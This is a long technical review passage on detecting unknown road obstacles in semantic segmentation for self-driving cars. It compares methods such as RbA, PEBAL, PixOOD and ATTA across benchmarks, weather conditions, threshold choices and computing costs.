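
The lower false positive rate is useful, but the detector is still unreliable. At 95% recall, the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle rises from about 6% to 23% on RoadObstacle21 and from about 5% to 39% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. The experiment also isn't fully independent, because Gottschalk helped develop entropy maximization and co-wrote the survey.

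RbA provides a second comparison, with a stronger starting point. The table lists its AP and FPR95, in that order, before and after training on outliers.

| Test images | RbA without outliers | RbA with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 61.0 / 10.6 | 70.8 / 6.3 |
| Fishyscapes Static, validation | 59.1 / 17.7 | 75.5 / 3.5 |
| RoadAnomaly | 78.5 / 11.8 | 85.4 / 6.9 |
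| RoadObstacle21, survey | 87.85 / 3.33 | 95.12 / 0.08 |
| RoadObstacle21, Mu and colleagues | – | 91.80 / 0.50 |

AP improves most on Static, whose objects are pasted in, with a gain of 16 points. On the real photographs the gain ranges from about four to ten points, depending on which RoadObstacle21 result belongs to the same network as the 87.85%. This uncertainty matters more for FPR95. At an FPR95 of 0.08%, nearly 80% of the flagged pixels belong to an obstacle, but at 0.50% only 37% do. Both shares are much higher than the 8% without outlier training.

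The choice of outliers can add almost as much again. RbA, for example, gained eight points on Fishyscapes Lost and Found from using drawn objects instead of pasted ones.

### Matched pairs for the other families

In each comparison in the next table, the anomaly detection method changes while the network stays the same or nearly the same. Each result cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Added method | Network or backbone | Test images | Post-hoc score | With the method |
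|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | WideResNet38 | LostAndFound | energy, 66.4 / 15.7 | 78.3 / 0.8 |
| ObsNet with attacks | DeepLabv3+, ResNet50 | StreetHazards | maximum softmax, 6.9 / 35.7 | 10.9 / 15.8 |
| NFlowJS | DeepLabv3+ | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, hidden | SML, 31.1 / 21.5 | 43.7 / 8.6 |
| FlowEneDet | DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | energy, 25.8 / 32.3 | 37.1 / 11.4 |
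| Feature distances | ViT-S | RoadAnomaly | energy, 56.4 / 34.5 | 79.5 / 19.8 |

All five methods raise AP and cut FPR95, by factors of 1.7 to 20. The results come from different images, so the table can't show which method is best. It also leaves out less favourable comparisons. ObsNet lowered FPR95 but also lowered AP on BDD-Anomaly, and feature distances from a ResNet50 did worse than energy on StreetHazards.

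The size of the gain also depends on which post-hoc score is the baseline. FlowEneDet gains 11 points of AP over energy, but only half a point over standardized max logits on the same network.

Fishyscapes offers another density comparison, between maximum softmax and older normalizing flows. AP rose from 12.9% with maximum softmax to 62.1% with the combined flows on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static, but only from 1.8% to 4.3% on the real obstacles of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Wizwand's *Unexpected Obstacle Detection on Fishyscapes Static (test)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists an mIoU of 80.3% for the entries whose AP matches these two methods, which suggests that both used the same segmentation network.

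Full resynthesis methods have no equally well-matched comparison with a post-hoc score. The Wizwand page lists an mIoU of 81.4% for the resynthesis entry, so that entry probably used a different network from the maximum softmax entry. The comparisons by Lis and colleagues can't substitute for a matched one because they used the area under the ROC curve instead of AP.

JSRNet comes closer to a matched comparison. Even without artificial obstacles, it had nearly twice the AP of the version based only on the segmentation network. But it adds both a reconstruction module and a trained final classifier, so the gain can't be attributed to reconstruction alone.

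Two other experiments isolate the redrawing step better, but their results differ on how much it helps. Adding DaCUP's inpainting filter to maximum softmax more than tripled its AP on RoadObstacle21, while removing the inpainted image from the road-erasing method lowered its AP by less than three points.

### PixOOD and PEBAL

PixOOD shows that a method can match outlier exposure without outlier data. On RoadObstacle21, its AP of 88.9% is seven points higher than that of the survey's outlier-trained DINOv2 network. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the two are almost equal, at 85.1% and 85.4%. Both use DINOv2, but differences in their decoders and backbone sizes may affect the comparison.

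PixOOD ranks first in the survey's main table for LostAndFound-NoKnown, but the table doesn't include this DINOv2 experiment or NFlowJS. NFlowJS has a higher AP and a lower FPR95 than PixOOD on that dataset, but its network was trained on many more street images.

PixOOD also does much worse when the test covers the whole scene. On RoadAnomaly21 its AP is 68.9% and its FPR95 is 54.3%, both worse than RbA's results without outlier data. Mu and colleagues list an AP of 96.4% for PixOOD on the older RoadAnomaly set, which contains similar photographs. That figure may come from scoring only the road, since PixOOD did far worse on full LostAndFound frames than on their road areas. If so, the same may be true of its 93.6% AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

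PEBAL trains on proxy outliers but scores below maximum softmax on RoadObstacle21, with an AP of 4.98% compared with 15.72%. PEBAL also scores lower on the validation images, at 10.5% compared with 43.4%, so its low score is probably not a typing error or a failed submission.

PEBAL's FPR95 on the hidden images is slightly better than maximum softmax's, at 12.7% compared with 16.6%. FPR95 and AP can disagree because AP depends heavily on the pixels with the highest scores. Normal pixels outnumber obstacle pixels by more than 300 to 1. If 3% of the normal road pixels scored higher than every obstacle pixel, AP would be at most about 5%, even with all the other pixels ranked perfectly. Ten of the 327 images contain about that much road, so PEBAL may fail badly on a few road surfaces instead of moderately on all of them.

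This result does not show that outlier exposure is harmful in general. PEBAL outperforms the energy score from the same backbone on LostAndFound and has a higher AP than maximum softmax on RoadAnomaly21.

### Gains in pixels and gains in objects

A detector can improve on pixel measures without finding more objects. In the survey's results for RoadObstacle21, outlier training cuts RbA's FPR95 by a factor of about 40 but raises its component F1 only from 50.4% to 57.4%. Without outlier training, RbA flags a lot of normal road at the low threshold used for FPR95. It raises fewer false alarms at the threshold used for component F1, so outlier training has fewer to remove.

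In the DINOv2 experiment, outlier training raises component F1 by about 17 points over the maximum logit on both test sets. On RoadObstacle21, the gain comes mainly from detections that cover the obstacles more completely. Average sIoU rises from 28% to 46%, while average PPV rises by only two points. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, PPV improves more, from 39% to 54%, and sIoU rises by about seven points.

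PixOOD has the highest AP in the survey's main table for LostAndFound-NoKnown, but its component F1 of 44.4% ranks only ninth of 16 methods, just behind PGN, the post-hoc gradient score, at 45.4%. PixOOD's average sIoU is only 30%, compared with 50% for PGN. Its image patches, though small, may be too coarse to outline distant obstacles.

Zheng and colleagues got their largest gains in object measures by adding SAM to RbA. Component F1 rose from 46.8% to 61.5% on RoadAnomaly21 and from 60.1% to 69.6% on RoadObstacle21. On RoadObstacle21, average sIoU barely changed while PPV rose by eight points, so the gain came mainly from fewer or cleaner false regions. AP rose by only 0.02 points on what appear to be the validation images, because RbA already scored above 98% there.

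Prompting SAM with RbA's score map, without further training, raised AP on RoadAnomaly by only half a point and slightly lowered it on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Most of the pixel-level gain therefore came from training the added parts on pasted objects.

Pixel ranking can also improve without a noticeable gain in object detection, as measured by component F1. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds information from a vision-language model to Mask2Anomaly and reports a gain of 6.4 points in AP on RoadAnomaly21. Its component F1 there is 48.7%, nearly the same as the 48.6% that Zheng and colleagues list for Mask2Anomaly.

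Some unknown objects share parts with known ones, which makes them hard to outline. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the detector flagged only parts of tyres and trailers because similar parts appear on Cityscapes vehicles. A lost tyre may therefore have a low sIoU even when the detector finds enough of it to trigger a warning.

Component F1 is also fairly lenient when a method fails to separate objects, unlike the scoring in *OoDIS* (2024), the benchmark used for SynOE-OD. *OoDIS* found only moderate performance for instance segmentation, even though current methods did well at labelling unknown pixels. Methods that drew boxes, including recent detectors that accept text prompts, clearly struggled in challenging conditions.

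### Whether better backbones reduce the gains

A better backbone might make the more demanding methods less useful, since a better post-hoc score leaves fewer mistakes to correct. The results of de Jorge and colleagues fit this idea. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, pasted outliers raised Mask2Anomaly's AP by 28 points from 36.8%, but raised RbA's by only 10 points from 61.0%. However, the two detectors differ in their training losses and scores as well as their networks.

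The gain from entropy maximization doesn't consistently shrink on stronger networks. Chan and colleagues found that it added 30 points of AP to DeepLabv3+ on LostAndFound but only 15 to the weaker DualGCN. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, it added about five points over the energy score with a WideResNet38 backbone. In the DINOv2 experiment, it added 25 points over the maximum logit, although that experiment used the filtered LostAndFound images and a different decoder.

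Density methods can gain even more from better features. In experiments by Galesso and colleagues on RoadAnomaly, distances to stored features gave no higher AP than energy with a ResNet50, but 23 points higher AP with a ViT-S.

The gains from adding SAM also don't steadily shrink as the original detector improves. On RoadAnomaly, Zheng and colleagues raised AP by 6.3 points for residual pattern learning (from 71.6%), 8.3 for Mask2Anomaly (from 79.5%) and 7.0 for RbA (from 85.4%). Larger versions of SAM helped RbA more, with gains of 4.3, 5.8 and 7.0 points from the smallest version to the largest.

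The current test sets may soon be too easy for pixel measures to show such differences. Shoeb and colleagues consider the available benchmarks saturated and call for new datasets with more complex street scenes, moving objects and partly hidden obstacles. On RoadObstacle21, several methods already have an AP above 93% and an FPR95 of 0.2% or less, but the best component F1 in the survey is 78.4%. A better backbone or training method could therefore still improve how well a detector separates and outlines obstacles, even if AP hardly changes.

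## New countries, bad weather and the choice of threshold

Nearly all the results so far come from detectors trained on Cityscapes and tested in daylight, often on roads much like those in the training images. A car's detector also has to work in other countries, at night and in rain, with a threshold chosen before the drive.

### Indian streets

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) presents ISSU, a collection of images from crowded Indian streets. Its 3,436 training images show only known classes. The static test part has 980 images from the same sources. The temporal part has 1,140 labelled frames from 103 short videos, filmed with a consumer dashcam with lower image quality. As in LostAndFound, many frames repeat the same object, with about ten frames per video.

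The annotators labelled the 19 Cityscapes classes as well as the unknown objects. An object counts as unknown only if it is on the road or within two metres of it. Examples include tyres, water tanks, animals, heaps of sand and deep potholes. Auto-rickshaws fit no Cityscapes class, but they are so common in India that Laskar and colleagues treat them as void. Unknown objects cover about 2.4% of the scored pixels in the static part and 1.4% in the temporal part.

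Training on the Indian images and testing on the static part involves little domain shift. Training on Cityscapes instead adds a change of country, and testing on the temporal part adds a change of camera. The table shows AP and then FPR95 for whole images, in percent. The results for EAM trained on Cityscapes come from the supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*.

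| Method | Outlier data | Static, trained on India | Static, trained on Cityscapes | Temporal, trained on India | Temporal, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | none | 20.3 / 39.4 | 11.4 / 73.7 | 6.2 / 56.5 | 4.8 / 80.7 |
| RbA | none | 75.7 / 73.4 | 43.3 / 97.3 | 36.5 / 94.9 | 15.7 / 98.5 |
| RbA | proxy objects | 79.1 / 3.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 37.7 / 29.4 | 24.6 / 91.6 |
| EAM | none | 77.1 / 5.9 | 51.5 / 96.3 | 45.2 / 92.9 | 30.3 / 96.1 |
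| EAM | proxy objects | 76.8 / 4.2 | 54.5 / 95.4 | 38.7 / 91.4 | 35.6 / 96.4 |
| UNO | proxy objects | 71.4 / 3.0 | 55.5 / 92.9 | 30.4 / 89.7 | 37.2 / 92.4 |

With Indian training images, outlier exposure hardly changes AP on the static part, but it cuts RbA's FPR95 from 73.4% to 3.9%. Training on Cityscapes instead lowers the AP of the Mask2Former methods by 16 to 32 points. EAM trained on Indian streets without outliers has a higher AP on both test parts than any of these methods trained on Cityscapes with outliers. A few thousand labelled images of local streets therefore helped more than outlier data did. UNO is an exception on the dashcam videos, where its AP was higher after training on Cityscapes.

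Outlier exposure helps RbA more when the country changes, adding 13 points of AP on the static part and 9 on the temporal part. But the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) stays above 80%, so the detector is still unusable at that recall.

These detectors find most of the unknown pixels. At a false positive rate of 5%, UNO trained on Cityscapes finds 79% of them in the static part and 70% in the temporal part, but only about 28% of the pixels it flags in the static part belong to unknown objects. Curves in the supplement show that recall for RbA and UNO reaches about 80% at a false positive rate of 15% or less, then stops improving until the threshold is low enough to flag much of the image. The remaining unknown pixels get scores as normal as those of ordinary street.

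### Pixel-level and mask-based methods on the road

The ranking changes when only the road and the unknown objects count. The table again gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Method | Static, trained on India | Static, trained on Cityscapes | Temporal, trained on India | Temporal, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSRNet | 85.7 / 8.4 | 80.7 / 11.9 | 52.1 / 26.5 | 25.5 / 41.6 |
| DaCUP | 85.5 / 100 | 86.0 / 9.2 | 56.8 / 100 | 69.5 / 20.4 |
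| PixOOD | 93.1 / 4.3 | 92.3 / 5.1 | 83.1 / 10.1 | 84.3 / 10.8 |
| RbA with outliers | 95.8 / 1.7 | 76.1 / 68.9 | 57.2 / 33.7 | 37.9 / 87.9 |
| UNO | 94.0 / 1.2 | 66.3 / 90.8 | 56.1 / 92.3 | 49.1 / 90.5 |

Laskar and colleagues conclude that pixel-level methods generalise better from Cityscapes to Indian roads, while methods built on Mask2Former do better when they can train on local images. PixOOD is the clearest case, since its results hardly depend on where the training images come from. Its large DINOv2 backbone may explain some of this stability. But JSRNet and DaCUP, which use an older convolutional network, also beat the Mask2Former methods on static images after training on Cityscapes. When the camera also changes, JSRNet loses most of its advantage.

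PixOOD has an AP of 20.3% on whole images and 93.1% on the road, which supports the suspicion that its best published results depend on ignoring everything beside the road. Laskar and colleagues attribute the many false alarms of pixel-level methods to their lack of any notion of an object. Object size also affects which method does better. On the smallest objects in the static part, PixOOD has a component F1 of 22.4% and RbA trained with outliers has 11.9%. On the largest, PixOOD has 20.3% and RbA has 69.9%.

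### Night, rain and sandstorms

Of the 980 static images in ISSU, 132 show night, dawn, rain or fog. When RbA is trained on Indian streets without outliers, its AP drops moderately, from 77.1% on the daylight images to 68.0% on these darker ones, but its FPR95 rises from 5.6% to 97.4%. This small group of images is therefore probably the reason for the poor FPR95 of 73.4% on the whole static part. Outlier exposure lowers FPR95 to 3.4% on the daylight images and 74.4% on the darker ones, so the problem remains on the darker images.

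*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of weather. Its benchmark, ComsAmy, contains 468 photographs collected from the web, with 48 kinds of unknown object. Of these images, 250 show clear weather and 218 show rain, night, frost, fog, blizzards or sandstorms. The settings range from city streets to deserts. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

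| Method | Clear weather | Adverse weather |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.9 / 68.3 | 19.3 / 83.1 |
| PEBAL | 40.4 / 55.4 | 21.3 / 84.2 |
| Residual pattern learning | 65.4 / 43.6 | 49.7 / 61.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly with DiffEEL | 72.9 / 31.5 | 52.3 / 54.1 |

In adverse weather, PEBAL is hardly better than maximum softmax, even though it was trained on outliers. Random scores would reach an AP of about 13% on the whole benchmark, so neither method is far above chance. Residual pattern learning remains much better than both, but it still loses 16 points.

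The two groups of images show different scenes and objects, so weather may not explain the whole gap. Xia and colleagues found the largest losses in sandstorms, blizzards and rain, and smaller ones at night and in frost or fog. The ranking is uncertain because these conditions average only about 36 images each.

The proposed remedy, DiffEEL, trains on a mix of generated objects and COCO objects, with their size, position and lighting adjusted to fit the street. It also replaces the energy score with the sum of two post-hoc scores, $s_{\text{ent}}+s_{\text{E}}$. For residual pattern learning on ComsAmy, the new training objects raised AP from 59.4% to 63.9%, and the combined score raised it to 66.0%. A new training loss then added only 0.1 points. On the hidden images of RoadObstacle21, however, residual pattern learning with DiffEEL had an AP of 84.5%, slightly below the 85.9% of an existing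 version with a contrastive loss.

### Adapting to new conditions with ATTA

A detector could also adjust to new conditions while the car is driving. ATTA (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) does this for networks with batch normalization, which subtracts a stored mean from each feature and divides by a stored standard deviation. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training images, but averages 4 at night. An ordinary piece of road at night then gets a value of −3, which was rare in training, so the detector may mistake the road for an unknown object.

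Recomputing the mean from the night image would bring the value back to 0. But if a cow fills half of the image, it shifts the mean too, and the adjustment makes the cow look more ordinary. ATTA therefore estimates the probability $q$ that the image has a domain shift, based on how far its feature statistics differ from the stored ones, and mixes the two means accordingly:

$$\mu=q\,\mu_{\text{image}}+(1-q)\,\mu_{\text{train}}$$

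With $q=0.8$, the new mean in the example is 5.2. An image that resembles the training data keeps nearly the stored value.

ATTA then trains the network briefly on the test image. Methods that adapt at test time often make the network more confident in its labels, which could include labelling the cow as a known class. ATTA adds "unknown" as a possible label for pixels with high anomaly scores, so training can also make the network more confident that these pixels are unknown.

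Gao, Yan and He report improvements for several existing detectors, with and without strong domain shift. Adjusting the means does not carry over directly to Swin backbones, which use a different kind of normalization. Laskar and colleagues released about 20,000 unlabelled video frames with ISSU to support research on adaptation.

### Unknown objects in LiDAR data

LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points instead of an image. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 scenes by day and night, including some in rain and snow, and placed or found unknown objects in 33 of them. They trained several networks only on normal data and compared five post-hoc scores with LIDO, a detector that works on features.

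Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, gave LIDO two output branches. The first learns a typical feature vector for each known class, and the second learns to give points from known classes long feature vectors. A point gets a high anomaly score if its vector in the second branch is short, or if it is far from every typical vector and its class probabilities are spread out.

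LIDO has the lowest FPR95 in DriveOSS, at 32.7%. The best post-hoc result is 45.9%, for RbA on the P3Former network. LIDO's AP is only 4.4%, compared with 12.6% for RbA on the Mask4Former3D network, but that combination has an FPR95 of 100%. The post-hoc scores depend heavily on the network. Maximum softmax has an FPR95 of 47.3% on one LiDAR network and 99.5% on another. LIDO's network also recognises the known classes best, so its lower FPR95 doesn't show how much the feature-based score contributes.

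### One threshold for every street

AP summarises performance across all thresholds, but a car needs a single threshold, chosen before it encounters the object. In the earlier energy example, clear road scored −12.01, and the same road with all logits 8 lower scored −4.01. A threshold of −6 would work for the first road but flag every pixel of the second.

SegmentMeIfYouCan uses the true labels to pick the threshold for its component F1, so a detector with a threshold fixed in advance would probably score lower. The benchmark also discards small flagged regions, which can remove real objects. On RoadAnomaly21, the limit is 500 pixels, so even a perfect outline of the smallest object, which covers 122 pixels, would be deleted.

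In ISSU, the choice of threshold determines whether the segmentation map is usable. RbA trained on Cityscapes with outliers has an mIoU of 57.5% on the static images. At the threshold that finds 95% of the unknown pixels, marking the flagged pixels as unknown lowers mIoU to 11.9%. At the threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate, mIoU is still 55.1%, but RbA finds only 79% of the unknown pixels.

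In *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object*, Zhao, Li and colleagues measured how narrow the useful range of thresholds can be. They tried a threshold at every 1% step between the lowest and highest anomaly scores in a dataset. On the validation images of RoadObstacle21, they list an AP of 96.9% for residual pattern learning, but its best IoU between flagged pixels and true objects was only 28.7%, and its average IoU over all thresholds was about 4%.

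These values are hard to reconcile. For precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{1}{1/P+1/R-1}$$

so an upper limit on IoU also limits precision at each level of recall. If no threshold gave an IoU above 28.7% for all pixels together, AP could be at most about 57%. Either much better thresholds lie between the 1% steps, or Zhao and colleagues averaged IoU over images. The first explanation would mean that a change of less than 1% of the score range can decide whether the mask is useful.

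### From anomaly scores to prompts

Zhao and colleagues developed S2M to avoid choosing a pixel threshold:

1. An existing detector, usually residual pattern learning, computes an anomaly score for each pixel.
2. An object detector turns the score map into boxes around suspicious regions. It trains on score maps of street images with pasted COCO objects.
3. SAM outlines the main object in each box.
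4. S2M combines all the outlines into one mask.

On the RoadObstacle21 validation images, S2M reached an IoU of 67.6%, compared with 28.7% for residual pattern learning at its best tested threshold. The coarse threshold search probably exaggerates this gain. On RoadAnomaly, the gain was smaller, from 51.0% to 58.5%. S2M had a worse AP than residual pattern learning on the RoadObstacle21 validation images (91.7% against 96.9%), but a better FPR95 (0.02% against 0.09%).

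S2M users don't have to choose a threshold, but its box detector still has to select which regions to box. The detector learned to do this from pasted objects, so S2M depends on outlier data even if the original anomaly score does not. Zhao and colleagues also show very small, translucent objects for which the detector produces no box, so SAM cannot outline them.

*UGainS* (Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues, 2023) gives SAM points instead of boxes. It applies a threshold to RbA's score map and picks 50 flagged pixels that lie far apart. SAM draws a mask around each point, and each mask gets the average RbA score of its pixels. UGainS then removes duplicate masks and adds the scores of the remaining masks to the original map.

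On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, this raised RbA's AP from 75.6% to 80.1% and lowered its FPR95 from 7.5% to 6.6%. It also raised AP for four other scores, but their FPR95 rose slightly or clearly. Without the original RbA map, FPR95 was 99.5%, probably because objects without a mask had no score of their own. Only 72% of the objects contained a sampled point.

UGainS still needs a threshold for the points, and a method can have a high pixel AP even if it misses many objects. Nekrasov and colleagues calculated that finding only the 25 largest of the 188 objects would give a pixel AP of 69.0%, but an AP of 13.8% if each object counted equally.

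### Which methods need real outliers for calibration

An engineer can choose a threshold that limits false alarms without having examples of unknown objects. To flag only 0.1% of normal pixels, the engineer sets the threshold at the score that 0.1% of pixels in held-back normal images exceed. This works for post-hoc scores, density models, reconstruction errors and detectors trained on proxy outliers. PixOOD's score already has a similar meaning. However, the normal images must resemble the streets where the car will drive, including at night and in rain.

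Estimating the same threshold's recall on unknown objects requires examples of such objects, which normal images don't provide. This is true for every family of methods. Outlier exposure and generated samples provide artificial examples, but a threshold that detects 95% of pasted sofas may detect a much smaller share of small debris on a wet road.

Some methods, such as Maskomaly and the meta classifier for entropy maximization, need labelled examples even before anyone chooses the final threshold. RbA without outliers, standardized max logits and PixOOD can compute their scores without such examples.

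A threshold calibrated on real unknown objects may still fail in new scenes. Yan and colleagues set each LiDAR detector's threshold to reach 95% recall on validation scenes containing such objects, then used it unchanged on the test scenes. LIDO had the highest IoU for unknown objects, at 1.07%. Its mIoU on the known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0% because it marked so many ordinary points as unknown.

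## Costs in segmentation accuracy, computing time and data

A post-hoc score uses a network that the car already runs, while most other methods lower accuracy on the known classes, take more computing time or need more data. The timings in the table come from different hardware and image sizes, so they don't show which method is fastest. The last column gives the loss of mIoU before the software marks any pixels as unknown.

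| Method | Outlier data | Retrains main network | Added at run time | Forward passes | Measured time | Loss of mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, energy | none | no | nothing | 1 | – | none |
| Standardized max logits | none | no | filters | 1 | about a quarter more than the network alone | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | none | if it lacks dropout | nothing | often 50 | 21 times ObsNet's (RTX 2080 Ti) | – |
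| Entropy maximization | COCO | yes | nothing | 1 | – | about 1 to 4 points |
| PEBAL | COCO | final block | nothing | 1 | – | 1.3 points |
| RbA with outliers | proxy objects | yes | nothing | 1 | – | 2.5 points |
| Residual pattern learning | COCO | no | side block | 1, plus the block | – | none |
| UEM | proxy objects | no | external module | 1, plus the module | – | none |
| ObsNet | none | no | second network of similar size | 2 | 1/21 of 50-pass dropout (RTX 2080 Ti) | none |
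| NFlowJS | generated patches | yes | nothing | 1 | – | none on StreetHazards |
| GMMSeg | none | yes | Gaussian mixtures | 1 | – | gain of 0.5 to 0.8 points |
| PixOOD, real-time version | none | no | separate DINOv2 network | 1 of its own | 13.3 ms (Jetson AGX Orin, 640 pixels wide) | none |
| SynBoost | void objects | no | generator and comparison networks | 1 per network | 1,514 ms (1080 Ti, 2048 by 1024 pixels) | none |
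| ATTA | none of its own | adjusts it for each image | nothing | probably 2 | nearly double the original detector's | – |

### Accuracy on known classes

In experiments by Shoeb and colleagues, outlier training lowered mIoU by 1.6 points for entropy maximization, 2.5 points for RbA, and about 2 points on their DINOv2 network. Liu and colleagues found smaller drops on the Cityscapes test images, 0.95 points for entropy maximization and 1.27 for PEBAL. PEBAL trains only the final classification block, so accuracy on the known classes can fall even when most of the network is frozen.

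Because mIoU is an average over 19 classes, a loss of 1.6 points could mean that every class loses 1.6 points or that a single class loses 30. Liu and colleagues warn that retraining can make a network mistake less common classes, such as fence and sidewalk, for common ones, such as road. Mistaking sidewalk for road creates a new problem on ordinary drives, whereas unknown objects such as lost tyres are rare. Anyone who fine-tunes a network on outliers should therefore check the IoU of each class.

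Retraining can raise accuracy slightly, as it did for GMMSeg. The size of any loss varies between datasets. When Besnier and colleagues trained the segmentation network itself on attacked images, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on BDD-Anomaly, far less than on CamVid OOD.

Monte Carlo dropout may also lower segmentation accuracy, because the network must include dropout. Di Biase and colleagues list an mIoU of 73.8% for a DeepLab with dropout and 80.3% for the network used for softmax entropy, though the two networks may differ in other ways.

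### What frozen networks need instead

Methods that freeze the segmentation network add parameters beside it. Liu and colleagues point out that residual pattern learning trains only the 30.9 million parameters in its side block, compared with about 137 million for entropy maximization and DenseHybrid. In the car, however, the side block makes the network more than a fifth larger, while entropy maximization adds no parameters.

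Freezing the network doesn't necessarily weaken detection. When Liu and colleagues combined their block with entropy maximization, AP on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found rose from 41.3% to 55.3%, and FPR95 fell from 37.7% to 7.5%.

Segmentation accuracy on the known classes can still fall if the software replaces the labels of flagged pixels. With its energy threshold at zero, residual pattern learning wrongly flagged an average of 1,949 pixels per Cityscapes validation image, about 0.1% of the scored pixels. The average was 4,361 without the contrastive loss, and 19,837 when the weight of the outlier loss was tripled as well.

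UEM works best with DINOv2 features. If the car's segmentation network has a different backbone, the car would probably have to run DINOv2 as well, which could take more computation than UEM itself.

Besnier and colleagues acknowledge that the size of ObsNet's second network is not ideal for real-time use. They measured ObsNet as 21 times faster than Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes on an RTX 2080 Ti. If 50 passes take 50 times as long as one, ObsNet and the segmentation network together take about 2.4 times as long as the segmentation network alone. An ensemble of three networks would take about three times as long, so ObsNet's speed advantage over it would be small.

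### The stages of resynthesis

Di Biase and colleagues timed the stages of SynBoost on a 1080 Ti graphics card, averaging over 100 runs. They also timed a light version with a faster segmentation network and generator.

| Stage | Input size in pixels | SynBoost | Light version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 2048 × 1024 | 1,256 ms | 47 ms |
| Redrawing | 1024 × 512 | 192 ms | 62 ms |
| Perceptual difference | 512 × 256 | 13 ms | 13 ms |
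| Comparison network | 512 × 256 | 53 ms | 53 ms |
| Total | – | 1,514 ms | 175 ms |

Most of the 1.5 seconds goes to the segmentation network. Redrawing and comparing add 258 ms, or 21% of the network's time. In the light version, they add 128 ms to a network that takes only 47 ms, so resynthesis adds proportionally more time when the network is fast. The light network also has a lower mIoU, 70.6% instead of 83.5%.

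At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in 1,514 ms and 2.4 metres in 175 ms. A second processor would barely shorten this delay, because the generator can start only after the label map is finished, and the comparison only after the image is finished.

### Test-time adaptation and large backbones

*ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) adapts the network to each image and restores the original values before the next one. Shoeb and colleagues report that this nearly doubles inference time. This is probably because the network has to process each image twice, once to collect its feature statistics and again with the adjusted values. To save time, ATTA then updates only the final classification block, and only once per image.

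The extra time brings little benefit on familiar streets. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, ATTA raised the AP of the energy score from 16.1% to 17.5% but worsened FPR95 from 41.8% to 43.3%. ATTA can help a great deal in poor conditions. When Gao and colleagues added smog, colour shifts and blur to Fishyscapes Static, PEBAL's FPR95 rose from 1.5% to 97.2%, and ATTA brought it down to 2.9%. A car could skip the second pass when the estimated shift is small, but its computer would still have to be fast enough to run both passes in fog.

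Shoeb and colleagues object to Swin-L, a backbone used with RbA, UNO and EAM, because of its size. Its roughly 200 million parameters take up 400 MB even at 16 bits each, but size alone doesn't determine speed. De Martino and colleagues knew of no systematic measurements of time and energy for anomaly segmentation on embedded automotive hardware before their own.

### The real-time version of PixOOD

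De Martino and colleagues aimed for 25 frames per second, or 40 ms per frame. They replaced PixOOD's DINOv2 backbone, ViT-L, with the smaller ViT-S and reduced the longer side of the image to 640 pixels. On the Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer, this version still took 234.7 ms per frame, mainly because the final scoring step ran on the CPU instead of the GPU.

Moving that step to the graphics processor cut the time to 62.1 ms and changed AP by less than 0.15%. Compiling the whole pipeline for the hardware and using 16-bit numbers reduced the time to 13.3 ms, or 75 frames per second. It takes 28.2 ms with images 896 pixels wide. The 640-pixel version takes 5.5 ms on a desktop RTX 4060. These times exclude loading and normalizing the image.

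Energy use on the Orin fell from at least 1.80 joules per frame to 0.44. However, lower numerical precision also caused the standard 16-bit version of the backbone's attention step to produce useless output on the Orin until the researchers replaced that version.

Changing the backbone does not seem to have reduced accuracy much. The small version's AP of 87.5% on the road area of LostAndFound is in line with published results for the large one. But this test used images of 2048 by 1024 pixels, which the backbone divides into 10,658 patches. An image reduced to 640 pixels wide has only 990 patches, each covering about 45 by 45 pixels of the original. An obstacle 20 pixels wide and high would fill only a fifth of a patch.

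De Martino and colleagues tested lower resolutions on railway scenes with artificial obstacles. AP was 43.6% at 1,792 pixels, 46.8% at 896 and 39.5% at 640, while FPR95 rose from 30.1% at the highest resolution to 37.4% at the lowest. With DINOv3, a newer backbone with slightly larger patches, AP fell from 56.8% to 10.6%. The 87.5% from full-size road images and the 75 frames per second from small ones therefore do not apply to the same detector.

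### The cost of data

Proxy outliers are cheap to obtain because COCO is public and its labels make it easy to remove images that contain known classes. SynBoost instead needs street images labelled with a void class and a separate outline for each object. StreetHazards has neither kind of label, so Di Biase and colleagues could not evaluate SynBoost on it.

Labelling images from new streets takes much more work than pasting in COCO objects, although local images helped more than pasted objects when the country changed. If the 3,436 Indian training images in ISSU took an hour and a half each to label, as Cityscapes images did, they required more than 5,000 hours.

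### A certified network that may not be retrained

Suppose a carmaker has an approved DeepLabv3+ network and would need a new approval to change its weights. This rules out entropy maximization, PEBAL, NFlowJS and GMMSeg. It also rules out ATTA, which changes the network for every image. The carmaker could run a fine-tuned copy beside the approved network and use it only for anomaly scores, but this would double the memory and computing time.

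Post-hoc scores, residual pattern learning, UEM, ObsNet, PixOOD and the resynthesis methods remain possible. The choice among them also depends on how much of the network the carmaker can access. Residual pattern learning and ObsNet use the network's intermediate features, which a supplier might not provide. SynBoost needs only the class probabilities and the image, and PixOOD needs only the image.

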